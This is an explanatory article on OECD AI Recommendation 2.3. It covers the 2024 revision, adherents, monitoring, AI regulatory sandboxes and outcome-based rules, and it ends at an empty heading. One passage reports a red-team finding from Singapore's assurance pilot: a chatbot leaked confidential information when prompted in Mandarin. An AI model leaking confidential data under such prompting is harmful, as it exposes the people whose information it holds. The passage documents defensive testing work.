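# OECD AI Recommendation 2.3: an agile, outcome-based and interoperable policy environment for AI

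## What Recommendation 2.3 says and what force it has

Recommendation 2.3 advises governments on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as it moves from research into everyday use. It is part of the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries that compare policies and agree on common standards. The OECD's governing Council adopted the full Recommendation on 22 May 2019, and ministers revised it on 3 May 2024. Under the current wording of 2.3, governments should consider testing AI systems in controlled settings. They should also base rules on results instead of methods, make their rules compatible with those of other jurisdictions, and review their existing laws.

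Recommendation 2.3 is part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Section 1 contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Section 2 contains 2.3 and four other recommendations to governments, which cover research funding (2.1), data and computing infrastructure (2.2), skills and the labour market (2.4) and international co-operation (2.5). OECD publications often call all ten "the OECD AI Principles", so 2.3 is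 also called "Principle 2.3".

### Adherents and legal status

Governments that formally commit to the Recommendation are called Adherents. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first 42 were the 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD Members. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents, including newcomers Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine, according to the OECD's report to its Council (OECD, 2024).

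In April 2024, the European Commission announced that it would declare the European Union's adherence to the Recommendation at the next month's ministerial meeting, and national delegations had no reservations, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-Members, by the count in the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). If those ten include the EU, there are now 48 Adherents. The OECD's overview page gives 47, which matches the total without Saudi Arabia.

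Adherents took on no legal duty. The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every Member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "a political commitment" and expects Adherents to "do their best" to carry it out. Most OECD standards are non-binding. In its yearly review of its standards, the OECD (2025) still reported a high level of implementation, and credited the evidence behind the standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. This is weak evidence about AI policy in particular, because the OECD was judging its own work and the review covers some 270 instruments on subjects as varied as export credits and tractor testing.

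Adherence has some practical uses. Countries must adhere to the Recommendation to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. The OECD dates Saudi Arabia's entry to February 2026, eight months after the country adhered. Legislators can also give the text legal effect by copying parts of it into law, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system in its AI Act.

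### The wording of 2019 and of 2024

The original Recommendation 2.3 had three sentences in two paragraphs. In the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers kept that structure but changed the heading and the opening, and added one sentence.

| Part of the text | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI" | "Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI" |
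| (a), from research to use | Promote a policy environment that supports "an agile transition" | Promote "an agile policy environment" that supports the transition |
| (a), experimentation | Governments "should consider using experimentation" in a controlled environment | Same wording |
| (a), outcome-based approaches | Absent | Governments "should also adopt outcome-based approaches" that leave flexibility |
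| (a), co-operation | Absent | Co-operate "within and across jurisdictions" to promote interoperable governance |
| (b), existing frameworks | Review and adapt them "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI" | Same wording |

The 2024 revision applies the word "agile" to something different, which changes what governments have to do. In 2019 it described how an AI system moves from laboratory to market, and a government could arguably have satisfied the sentence with quick approvals under fixed rules. Since 2024 it has described the policy environment, so the rules themselves have to be able to change quickly. The new sentence also brings in other authorities, which the paragraph had not mentioned before. "Within" jurisdictions covers, for instance, a data protection authority and a medical regulator in the same country, while "across" covers relations between countries,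 which only Recommendation 2.5 addressed in 2019.

Nobody can enforce the Recommendation, so its verbs are the best guide to how much the Adherents promised. Governments "should consider using" experimentation, so a ministry complies even if it studies a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product for a limited time) and then decides against it. For outcome-based approaches, in which the rule sets the result and the regulated party chooses the method, the verb is "adopt", so studying the idea is not enough. It is a little surprising that experimentation kept the weaker verb, because by 2024 the OECD could point to AI sandboxes in Norway and Spain, while its report gave no example of outcome-based approaches under that name.

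The phrase "as appropriate" occurs three times in the four sentences, after the testing and scaling-up of AI systems, after co-operation between jurisdictions, and after "review and adapt". The Recommendation doesn't define what is appropriate or set a procedure for deciding it, so each government decides for itself. In the new sentence the phrase comes at the end, where it may qualify only the co-operation, or the outcome-based approaches as well. On the wider reading, a government may keep prescriptive rules, which lay down the steps to follow, wherever it thinks they are suitable, and "should also adopt" then means little more than "should consider".

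### Why the OECD changed the text

The OECD attributes the new wording on co-operation to the growing number of AI policy initiatives worldwide, in paragraphs 66 to 69 of its April 2024 report, a review that the Council ordered when it adopted the Recommendation. By then, governments had taken different approaches. Canada, Brazil and the EU were working on general AI laws. Israel and the United Kingdom preferred non-binding principles for existing regulators to apply sector by sector, and the United States combined a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" with an executive order. Many more Adherents, from Australia to Egypt, had issued ethical guidelines. A company that sells the same system in several of these places has to deal with several regimes.

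The OECD considered the old heading too broad because "an enabling policy environment" could refer to many policy areas unrelated to AI. It proposed naming governance in the heading and adding that different governance frameworks should be interoperable, meaning compatible and able to deal with common problems. It distinguished this from technological interoperability, which was sensible because the 2024 text of Recommendation 2.2 also uses "interoperable", but for the digital ecosystem in which AI systems have to work together.

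The third reason was that experimentation is only one option for agile regulation. The OECD noted that its earlier work, chiefly a 2021 Recommendation on agile regulation, had identified others that the text could mention. It did not name outcome-based rules at this point or offer evidence of how they perform, so the commitment to them, which is the firmest new one in Recommendation 2.3, has the least published justification.

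The OECD's web page *Providing an enabling policy environment for AI (Principle 2.3)* quotes the 2024 wording in full, but its explanation does not discuss outcome-based approaches or co-operation between jurisdictions. It says that policy should be flexible enough to keep up with AI while remaining safe and providing legal certainty. Governments can run experiments in "start-up mode", in which they put an experiment into practice, evaluate and modify it, and then expand, shrink or drop it according to the results. The OECD wants oversight and assessment alongside such experiments, and sees room for codes of conduct and voluntary standards developed by companies.

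The 2024 report proposed no change to paragraph (b). Its discussion of existing law started from the Recommendation's preamble, which already notes that human rights, consumer, data protection, intellectual property and competition laws apply to AI and that some of these laws may need reassessment. The OECD's main example was copyright. The US Copyright Office had opened an inquiry into generative AI in August 2023, and the EU had included in the AI Act a requirement that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content.

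### Innovation, competition and harm

Paragraph (b) can be criticised for telling governments to review their laws to encourage innovation and competition without mentioning injury, discrimination or loss of privacy. This makes it easier to quote in support of removing protections than adding them. The omission became more noticeable in the 2024 revision, when ministers added provisions on misuse, disinformation and the ability to override or shut down a harmful system to Section 1 but left paragraph (b) unchanged.

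Under the opening sentence of Section 2, Adherents are to implement all five recommendations "consistent with the principles in section 1", with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. A review of the law under 2.3 should therefore respect human rights and privacy (principle 1.2), keep AI systems free of unreasonable safety and security risks (1.4), and preserve accountability and risk management (1.5). The OECD's examples of action under 2.3 support this reading. They include the EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they reach the market.

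The reply is convincing as a reading of the whole document, and it shows that 2.3 is not a mandate for deregulation. A narrower complaint still stands, because paragraph (b) instructs governments to look for obstacles to innovation and competition, while the consistency clause rules out some reforms without instructing governments to look for gaps in protection.

### How the OECD monitors implementation

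The OECD relies mainly on governments' own reports. Since 2020 it has run a survey in which national contact points enter their country's AI policies twice a year on a form with fields for budget, target group and type of instrument. The answers go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the organisation's AI policy website. In January 2024, by the OECD's count, the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The EU and the 46 Adherents at the time had reported 850 of them.

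The 2024 report breaks this figure down for three of the five recommendations to governments: about 290 initiatives on research and development (2.1), 400 on the digital ecosystem (2.2) and over 200 on skills and work (2.4). These alone add up to more than 850, so some initiatives must be counted under several headings. For 2.3 the report gives no figure, only a selection of national examples. The OECD nevertheless concluded that "evidence indicates progress" on 2.3, using the same wording for all ten principles. The examples show that governments were active in the field, but not how many of the Adherents were, or whether the Recommendation was the reason.

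A questionnaire in December 2023 collected the views of delegates to the OECD's working party on AI governance. Most reported benefits from adherence, such as a common basis for national strategies. Some found the principles hard to put into practice because they are so general, and also mentioned a lack of technical knowledge and money. The complaint about generality was mainly about the values-based principles of Section 1, though "agile policy environment" is hardly more specific. Several Adherents said the principles might not be enough to deal with the risks of AI without further measures such as regulation. The OECD did not give the overall number of respondents, and its two charts of opinion on generative AI are based on 17 and 7 answers, so it is difficult to know how widely any of these views were held.

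The next full report to the Council is due by May 2029, within five years of the revision, and later ones are due at least every ten years. The OECD (2026) published the method for a newer instrument, the OECD.AI Index, in February 2026. The index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments, so 2.3 has its own measure, with yearly updates. So far the index covers only OECD Members, which leaves out Adherents such as Brazil and Singapore. The OECD warns against treating it as a ranking or as an absolute measure of implementation.

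### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD released the AI Policy Toolkit, an online platform, in June 2026 in response to the complaint about practicality. The work began with a ministerial meeting a year earlier. The OECD's launch post presents the toolkit as a shift from defining good AI policy to showing how to build it.

An official first completes a six-part questionnaire, ranging from governance and institutions to human capital and education, and marks each possible measure as absent or unknown, planned, in progress or implemented. The platform then lists the gaps and retrieves examples of other countries' measures, preferably from the same region. Three language models screen the candidate documents for relevance, and OECD analysts check the doubtful ones. A planned third component, factsheets on how to implement each measure, was not yet available at the first release, according to the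 OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. This is a limitation because the officials the OECD interviewed during development said that carrying out a policy was harder than drafting it, and that they needed to know how other countries had put their measures into practice.

The designers organised the questionnaire by field of government work because they did not want it to serve as a compliance audit. An earlier draft was organised by principle, but it was unclear whether regulatory sandboxes belonged under governance or the policy environment. The heading of Recommendation 2.3 has included both terms since 2024, and such overlaps may be partly why nobody has published a count of initiatives under the recommendation.

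The database behind the Toolkit has grown to 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. Governments still submit them voluntarily, and the OECD does not check whether the policies work. A ministry considering a sandbox can use the Toolkit to see which other governments run one, but it will need other sources for evidence of the results.

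## Testing AI under supervision: regulatory sandboxes

Governments usually use regulatory sandboxes for the controlled testing that Recommendation 2.3 describes. The idea comes from financial technology (fintech). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first official fintech sandbox in 2015, and by late 2020 there were 73 in 57 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The approach has since spread to AI. By February 2025 the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation that works on data governance, had identified more than 60 sandboxes related to AI, data and technology, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*.

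The Datasphere Initiative distinguishes regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises the testing, from operational sandboxes, which supply the data and infrastructure for it. Hybrids do both, and the OECD counts the UK's "supercharged sandbox" among them. Some regulatory sandboxes exempt participants from particular rules, while others mainly advise them on how to comply.

### From application to exit report

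The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox and sets rules for each stage of a test. Article 57 sets out the main duties and protections, and Article 58 lists what the European Commission's detailed rules must include. The Commission adopted those rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, whose recitals appear in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) changed before adoption, so its procedural details may differ from those in the final articles.

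Suppose a start-up has developed software that ranks job candidates, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk. Under the draft, the start-up is eligible for a sandbox if the software is not yet on the market or in use, or if the start-up is about to modify it substantially. Public bodies can apply on the same terms. Applicants may also bring a partner, such as an employer that plans to use the software.

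The start-up fills in a form, and the authority weighs the proposal against five criteria in the draft:

- whether the company needs a sandbox because of a specific regulatory or practical problem
- how much regulators and the sector could learn
- the benefit to the public
- the proposal's maturity and economic viability
- how innovative the system is

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, objected that the AI Act contains no test of economic viability and that authorities might find it "complex or even impossible" to assess. The recitals of the adopted regulation discuss maturity but not economic viability. The authority has three months to decide on an application, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Small and medium-sized firms have priority and normally take part for free, while larger firms may have to pay the authority's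 actual costs.

After admission, the start-up and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. The draft requires the plan to state an end date, the objectives, the legal requirements under examination and whether the system processes personal data. If the risks warrant it, the plan must also include safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The plan for the recruitment software might cover only the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. The company stays responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox does not cover. If it wants to try the software on real applicants, the plan must also describe that test.

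During the test, the authority gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examines whether the company's countermeasures work. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part in the supervision. Under Article 58, the test's length must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it.

Significant risks must be adequately mitigated. If effective mitigation is impossible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The draft also allows suspension if the company has broken the plan, or if it asks to stop and gives reasons.

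The authority then issues two documents, a written proof and an exit report. The proof, which the company has to request, lists the activities the company completed successfully. Under the draft, it also lists the legal requirements that the authority evaluated. The exit report adds results and lessons. The draft requires the authority to deliver this report within two months, explain how the regulatory problems were resolved, and record any serious incidents.

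### What a participant gains

A participant gets advice from the authority that will enforce the law, and some protection if the advice turns out to be wrong. It will not have to pay administrative fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

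The usual rules on liability for damage still apply during the test. If the ranking software harms an applicant in a way those rules cover, the company owes the same compensation as it would outside the sandbox.

It is less clear who gets the protection from fines. The sentence in Article 57 that grants it refers only to "prospective providers", although existing providers can also take part.

The two documents have limited legal force. A company may use them as evidence in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Assessors and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". But under the recitals of the adopted regulation, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity and does not amount to approval for the market. Under the draft, neither document counted as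 a declaration of conformity, a provider's formal statement that its system meets the AI Act's requirements. The start-up must still complete the assessment, which it carries out itself for recruitment software, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree with the sandbox authority.

Admission gives no general permission to use personal data either. Article 59 of the AI Act has a special rule for reusing such data to develop systems in the public interest. For all other systems, the EDPS advised the Commission to state explicitly that processing personal data still requires a valid legal basis under data protection law.

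The OECD's 2023 paper describes sandboxes in which participants obtain a waiver, a temporary exemption from a specific legal provision or compliance process such as a licence requirement. Testing usually lasts no more than six months. A waiver lets a company do something that would otherwise be illegal, so the regulator can see what happens without the rule and judge whether it is necessary. An AI Act sandbox leaves most rules in force and gives companies guidance on complying with them, which makes it better for finding out whether a rule is clear than whether it is necessary. One disadvantage of waivers is that people affected by a test may lose a legal protection while it lasts.

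### The EU timetable and the Council Recommendation

The AI Act originally required national sandboxes to be operational by 2 August 2026, but a year earlier most governments were far from ready. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 note from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a working sandbox, while five member states were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. The count leaves one of the 27 member states unaccounted for.

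The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. A government can also meet the obligation by joining another country's sandbox, provided its companies get equivalent coverage.

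The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for AI systems it supervises, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office would have to give priority to small and medium-sized firms and to slightly larger "small mid-caps".

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on a separate Council Recommendation with common principles for sandboxes in general. It asks governments to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidentiality, to have procedures for ending tests that fail or could cause harm, and to collect and analyse the results, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Commission had proposed it for "areas not yet covered by EU legislation", according to its press release in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles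 regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). That scope excludes AI Act sandboxes, which keep their own binding rules. An AI product could still enter a general sandbox if the obstacle is another law, such as national traffic rules for self-driving vehicles.

Sandboxes under the Council Recommendation may include temporary exemptions from the law, so the EU now promotes the waiver model alongside the AI Act's guidance model. In its *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*, the Commission denied that this is deregulation, arguing that the exemptions are temporary and safeguards stay in place. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) called the proposal "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The two views are compatible, because an exemption ends with the test, but a successful test gives the authorities an argument for changing the rule permanently.

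### What governments have built

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. The country's AI supervision agency, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish introductory and technical guides to the AI Act in December 2025. The guides explain what compliance involves in practice. Companies outside the sandbox can use them too, so the sandbox can help more companies than those that took part. It is too early to know whether systems built with the guides are any safer.

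Singapore concentrated on technical testing. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot brought together 17 organisations that deploy AI, from nine countries, and 16 specialist testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. They tested applications such as chatbots and summarisation tools, including some for healthcare, finance and human resources. One chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. Testing only in English would not have revealed the leak, which is a strong argument for testing a system in every language its users speak.

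In July 2025 Singapore followed the pilot with a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which testers look for invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. The OECD's review lists practical guidance and access to testers as the benefits for companies and mentions no legal exemptions, so the scheme is closer to an operational sandbox than to the waiver model.

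Brazil's sandbox for AI and data protection has three stages: training of the selected participants by a partner university, experiments, and evaluation. Starting with training is sensible for small companies that would otherwise struggle with the procedure. Korea has long experience of regulatory experiments in many sectors, and several ministries take part in its sandbox. Its experience shows that very strict safety and consumer protection conditions can discourage companies, especially small ones, from applying.

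Norway and the United Kingdom already had sandboxes for AI products by 2022, according to Marcelin. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, selected ten of 63 applicants for its sandbox in 2019. Other governments have had to deal with the cost of sandboxes and the number of regulators involved. Israel has a fund that pays for legal advice and mentoring for regulators starting an AI sandbox and gives grants to participating companies. Luxembourg's sandbox brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies.

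### Evidence from fintech

Most of the figures on sandbox results come from finance, especially the FCA's sandbox. The OECD's 2023 paper collected them from other publications. Of the firms that completed the FCA sandbox's first round, 40% later received funding. The sandbox had supported more than 700 firms, which reached the market on average 40% faster than the FCA's standard authorisation time would allow. The paper also reports that fintech investment was 6.6 times higher after successful testing. It presents this as another way of expressing the 40% funding figure, but the first is a multiple of investment and the second is a share of firms.

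These figures do not isolate the effect of the sandbox. Fintech regulators commonly admit firms that are innovative, well prepared and ready to test, and such firms might have raised money and reached the market quickly anyway. Interpreting the 40% funding figure requires knowing how many similar firms outside the sandbox found investors in the same period. Investors may also treat admission as a mark of quality, so a sandbox could shift money from competitors to its participants without increasing total investment.

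Even a real effect in fintech might not carry over to AI. Many financial firms need a licence before they can trade, so quicker authorisation removes an obstacle. Most AI software needs no licence, and a company leaves an AI Act sandbox without approval. The FCA could also answer many questions about financial rules by itself, whereas a test of medical AI may need the agreement of a medicines agency, a data protection authority and an AI regulator.

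AI sandboxes have produced guides and test findings, but the OECD's review contains no measurements of their effect on time to market, compliance or harm. The review acknowledges that impact is difficult to measure, and suggests tracking how quickly compliant systems reach the market, how clear the rules become and which laws change as a result. In the EU, authorities must report every year, starting one year after their sandbox opens, so the first report on a sandbox that opens at the deadline will be due in August 2028. Authorities could learn more by also tracking rejected applicants. The 53 applicants that the ICO turned down in 2019 would have made a useful comparison group, though an imperfect one because the ICO did not choose the ten participants at random.

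### Objections and replies

Companies may seek out the most lenient sandbox. Marcelin warned that this could happen in the EU if some national authorities have fewer resources than others, and the OECD's 2023 paper adds that regulators might lower their safeguards to attract innovators. The EU has responded with uniform selection criteria and common templates. AI Act sandboxes also waive few rules, which leaves less room for leniency. But authorities have discretion in applying the law to each project, and under Article 58 participation has the same legal effects across the EU. A generous exit report from one country is therefore useful in all of them, which gives companies more reason to look for a lenient authority. The risk is greater between countries that grant waivers and have no common rules.

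Many regulators also lack the staff and expertise to run a sandbox. A 2019 survey of financial regulators, cited in the OECD's 2023 paper, found that a quarter had launched sandbox initiatives without first evaluating feasibility, demand or likely effects. Regulators described themselves as "unprepared for the level of effort and resources required". A business group put the cost of running a sandbox at USD 1 million. An authority may also reject a good AI project because its examiners do not understand the technology. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies capacity as a challenge for member states, along with coordination and attractiveness to providers. The appliedAI Institute, a German research institute, recommends bringing in external experts. Countries can also share staff by running a joint sandbox.

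These remedies are less convincing for the most capable AI models. Participants in the OECD's webinar asked how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise tests of "frontier-level" systems, and the review does not answer the question. The AI Office would be the obvious supervisor in the EU, but its sandbox is optional and gives priority to smaller firms, while the developers of the most capable models are mostly large companies. Spain and Singapore have shown that supervised testing is feasible for particular applications, but supervising the development of a frontier model is much harder.

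Sandboxes also treat competitors unequally, because participants get advice and protection from fines that others do not. Selecting participants by novelty can make this worse. Chinese Taipei's financial regulator had a policy of refusing later applicants with a similar business model for lack of "innovativeness", which rewards whoever applies first. Advocate General Maduro, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, argued in an opinion that unequal treatment in an experiment is acceptable if the experiment is temporary and follows objective criteria. The AI Act's open applications and right of appeal help to meet those conditions. Competitors would benefit more from seeing the results, but an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. The Commission's draft would let authorities publish non-confidential key findings without the company's agreement, which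 would remove much of the unfairness.

The lessons of a sandbox may also never reach the law. According to the OECD's review, turning results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea. But a project in the fifth round of the FCA's sandbox led to changes in anti-money-laundering rules that let financial institutions use customers' electronic identities. More often, regulators issue guidance on existing law, as Spain did, which is reasonable when the law is sound but unclear. Under the AI Act, authorities' annual reports must include lessons learned and, where relevant, recommendations on revising the Act. The Commission takes these reports into account "where appropriate". The exit reports contain the detailed evidence, but the Commission can read them only with the company's consent.

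## Outcome-based rules and the review of existing law

Recommendation 2.3 covers sandbox tests, which end within months. Its passages on outcome-based approaches and existing law cover the ordinary rules that apply for as long as a product is in use.

### Three types of rule

A limit on a factory's emissions is a typical outcome-based rule, because the factory may use any technology that keeps it under the limit. A prescriptive rule would require a particular filter. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a management-based rule as a duty to plan towards a public goal, with freedom over how to reach it. Such a rule fixes neither the result nor the method.

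Suppose a legislature wants to stop recruitment software from discriminating. It could write the requirement in any of the three forms. The details below are invented.

| Type of rule | The requirement | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Developers must delete sex, ethnic origin and age from the training data | The data and the record of how the developer prepared them |
| Outcome-based | Among equally qualified applicants, selection rates for different groups may differ by no more than five percentage points | The selection rates, in real use or in a standard test |
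| Management-based | Developers must look for ways the system could discriminate, test for them, correct what they find and keep records | The plan, the test results and whether staff acted on them |

The prescriptive version is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to satisfy without solving the problem. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) points out that a model barred from using race can still learn to discriminate through correlated variables, such as postcodes. The ban can even backfire, because a developer without data on ethnicity cannot compare results between ethnic groups. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that had learned to favour men from historical data in which most applicants were male. Deleting the applicants' sex from that data might still have left many other clues to it.

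The outcome-based version addresses the harm directly, but someone has to decide who counts as equally qualified, and a small employer hires too few people for its selection rates to be statistically meaningful. The management-based version suits employers of any size, but a company can keep excellent records about a system that discriminates.

Recommendation 2.3 does not define "outcome-based", and people often use the term for any flexible rule. However, Coglianese and Crum's case for flexible AI regulation is partly a case against the outcome-based rules that Recommendation 2.3 names. They group rules that set fixed performance levels with prescriptive rules, call both "guardrails", and recommend management-based "leashes" instead.

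### What the 2021 Recommendation adds

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) covers new technology in general and contains much of the detail that Recommendation 2.3 lacks. It advises governments to develop "more outcome-focused" regulation using digital technology and large data sets, and to assess their rules in shorter, repeated cycles. It also endorses non-binding approaches, provided governments can monitor the results.

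The OECD's accompanying *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* describes a shift from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn". It advises governments to keep prescriptive rules for cases that need them, notably where companies need legal certainty. Elsewhere, it recommends defining performance indicators and reviewing them regularly. The OECD acknowledges that outcome-based rules can leave companies unsure how to comply, and suggests clear guidance and voluntary standards, backed by liability law.

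The OECD also holds that outcome-based rules can be more effective in new policy areas where there is little evidence. This is doubtful, because a regulator with little evidence may know neither which steps to prescribe nor which indicator to choose. The advice works best where the desired result is clear and only the method is uncertain.

### How Adherents regulate AI

Western AI regulation so far has been mostly management-based, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Four Adherents have quite different laws that broadly fit this description, though each Adherent also uses other types of rule.

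The United Kingdom's non-binding principles for existing regulators, published in 2023, cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The OECD noted in its 2024 report that they reflect its principles. The binding rules come from older law. The Equality Act 2010, for example, predates modern recruitment software, but it forbids employers to put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage whatever technology they use, which is close to an outcome-based rule.

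The British government asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Parliament did amend existing law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions but kept people's right to contest them and to have a human intervene.

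Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no fines, and penalties come only from other laws. Companies are expected to co-operate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice. In 2021 the OECD accepted this kind of non-binding approach on the condition that governments can monitor results, so the approach depends heavily on how well the government investigates.

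Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Providers of "high-impact" systems, including some used in hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human oversight, be able to explain results and keep records. These duties are management-based. Companies must also label AI-generated content, a more prescriptive requirement. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about USD 20,000), and the government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

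The EU AI Act combines all three types. It bans some practices, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process. It also requires results such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number. European standards bodies are to supply the technical detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Coglianese and Crum cite the Act's requirement on the "statistical properties" of training data as a guardrail. But the Act requires only "appropriate" properties, so the standards will largely determine how rigid the requirement is.

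### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act shows how a small change in wording can move a duty from one type to another. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They did not have to guarantee that staff understood the systems they worked with, but the duty was still directed at that result.

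The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organisations no longer have to achieve a specific outcome. In practice they should document their training and awareness programmes, but do not have to certify each person's competence. The Commission and member states must support these efforts. Deployers of high-risk systems still have stricter duties on competence and training.

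An employer might give its recruiters a one-hour course on their ranking software. An inspector could have asked whether the recruiters could recognise a bad ranking under the original wording of the rule. Under the new wording, the course is the main evidence of compliance, even if the recruiters learned little from it.

The change makes compliance easier to prove but moves away from the approach that Recommendation 2.3 favours. The original was a poor outcome-based rule because the Act gave no test for what was "sufficient". Legislators could have defined the sufficient level for particular jobs, but they removed the required outcome instead. That is understandable, because the duty covers organisations as different as a hospital and a shop with a chatbot.

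### When outcomes can be measured

The best argument for outcome-based rules is that they outlast changes in technology. A ban on discriminatory hiring applies whether an employer uses a paper form, a ranking algorithm or an AI agent that conducts interviews, while a rule about training data may be obsolete in a few years. Outcome-based rules also let companies look for the cheapest way to comply and improve it without asking for permission.

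Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, regards much of the superiority of outcome-based rules as theoretical. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), he argues that researchers know surprisingly little about how such rules work in practice, and describes several ways they go wrong. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Other companies satisfy the letter of a standard in whatever way costs them least. Flexibility also does not prevent conflict, as businesses and environmental groups have both sued the US Environmental Protection Agency over its emissions standards.

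A regulator can also choose too narrow an outcome. US rules once required childproof medicine containers, but many adults found them hard to open and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early airbags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. A recruitment rule that measured only differences between men and women could fail in the same way if developers met it at the expense of disabled applicants.

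In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2015) argues that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured", so regulators must be able to check the results. He does not reject outcome-based rules, and he accepts that fraud and narrow goals can undermine any type of regulation.

Some AI products meet this condition. Coglianese and Crum see no difficulty in requiring an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same test as any other brake. General-purpose models are harder to test because people use them for so many things. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares this problem with crash testing. Engineers understand the forces in a crash, so they can infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model can pass a safety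 benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) and still behave unsafely in daily use.

The case for waiting for results also depends on whether the harm can be remedied. An employer can compensate a rejected applicant or reconsider the application, so a regulator can wait. Regulators need evidence before a product is used when the harm is irreversible, as when a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone.

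Management-based rules can supply some of that evidence, and Coglianese and Lazer found support for them in case studies of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The Arizona crash shows their limits, because the company had a person supervising the system and the supervision failed. A regulator therefore has to check whether a safeguard works, which brings back part of the measurement problem.

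### Claims of low risk from the most capable models

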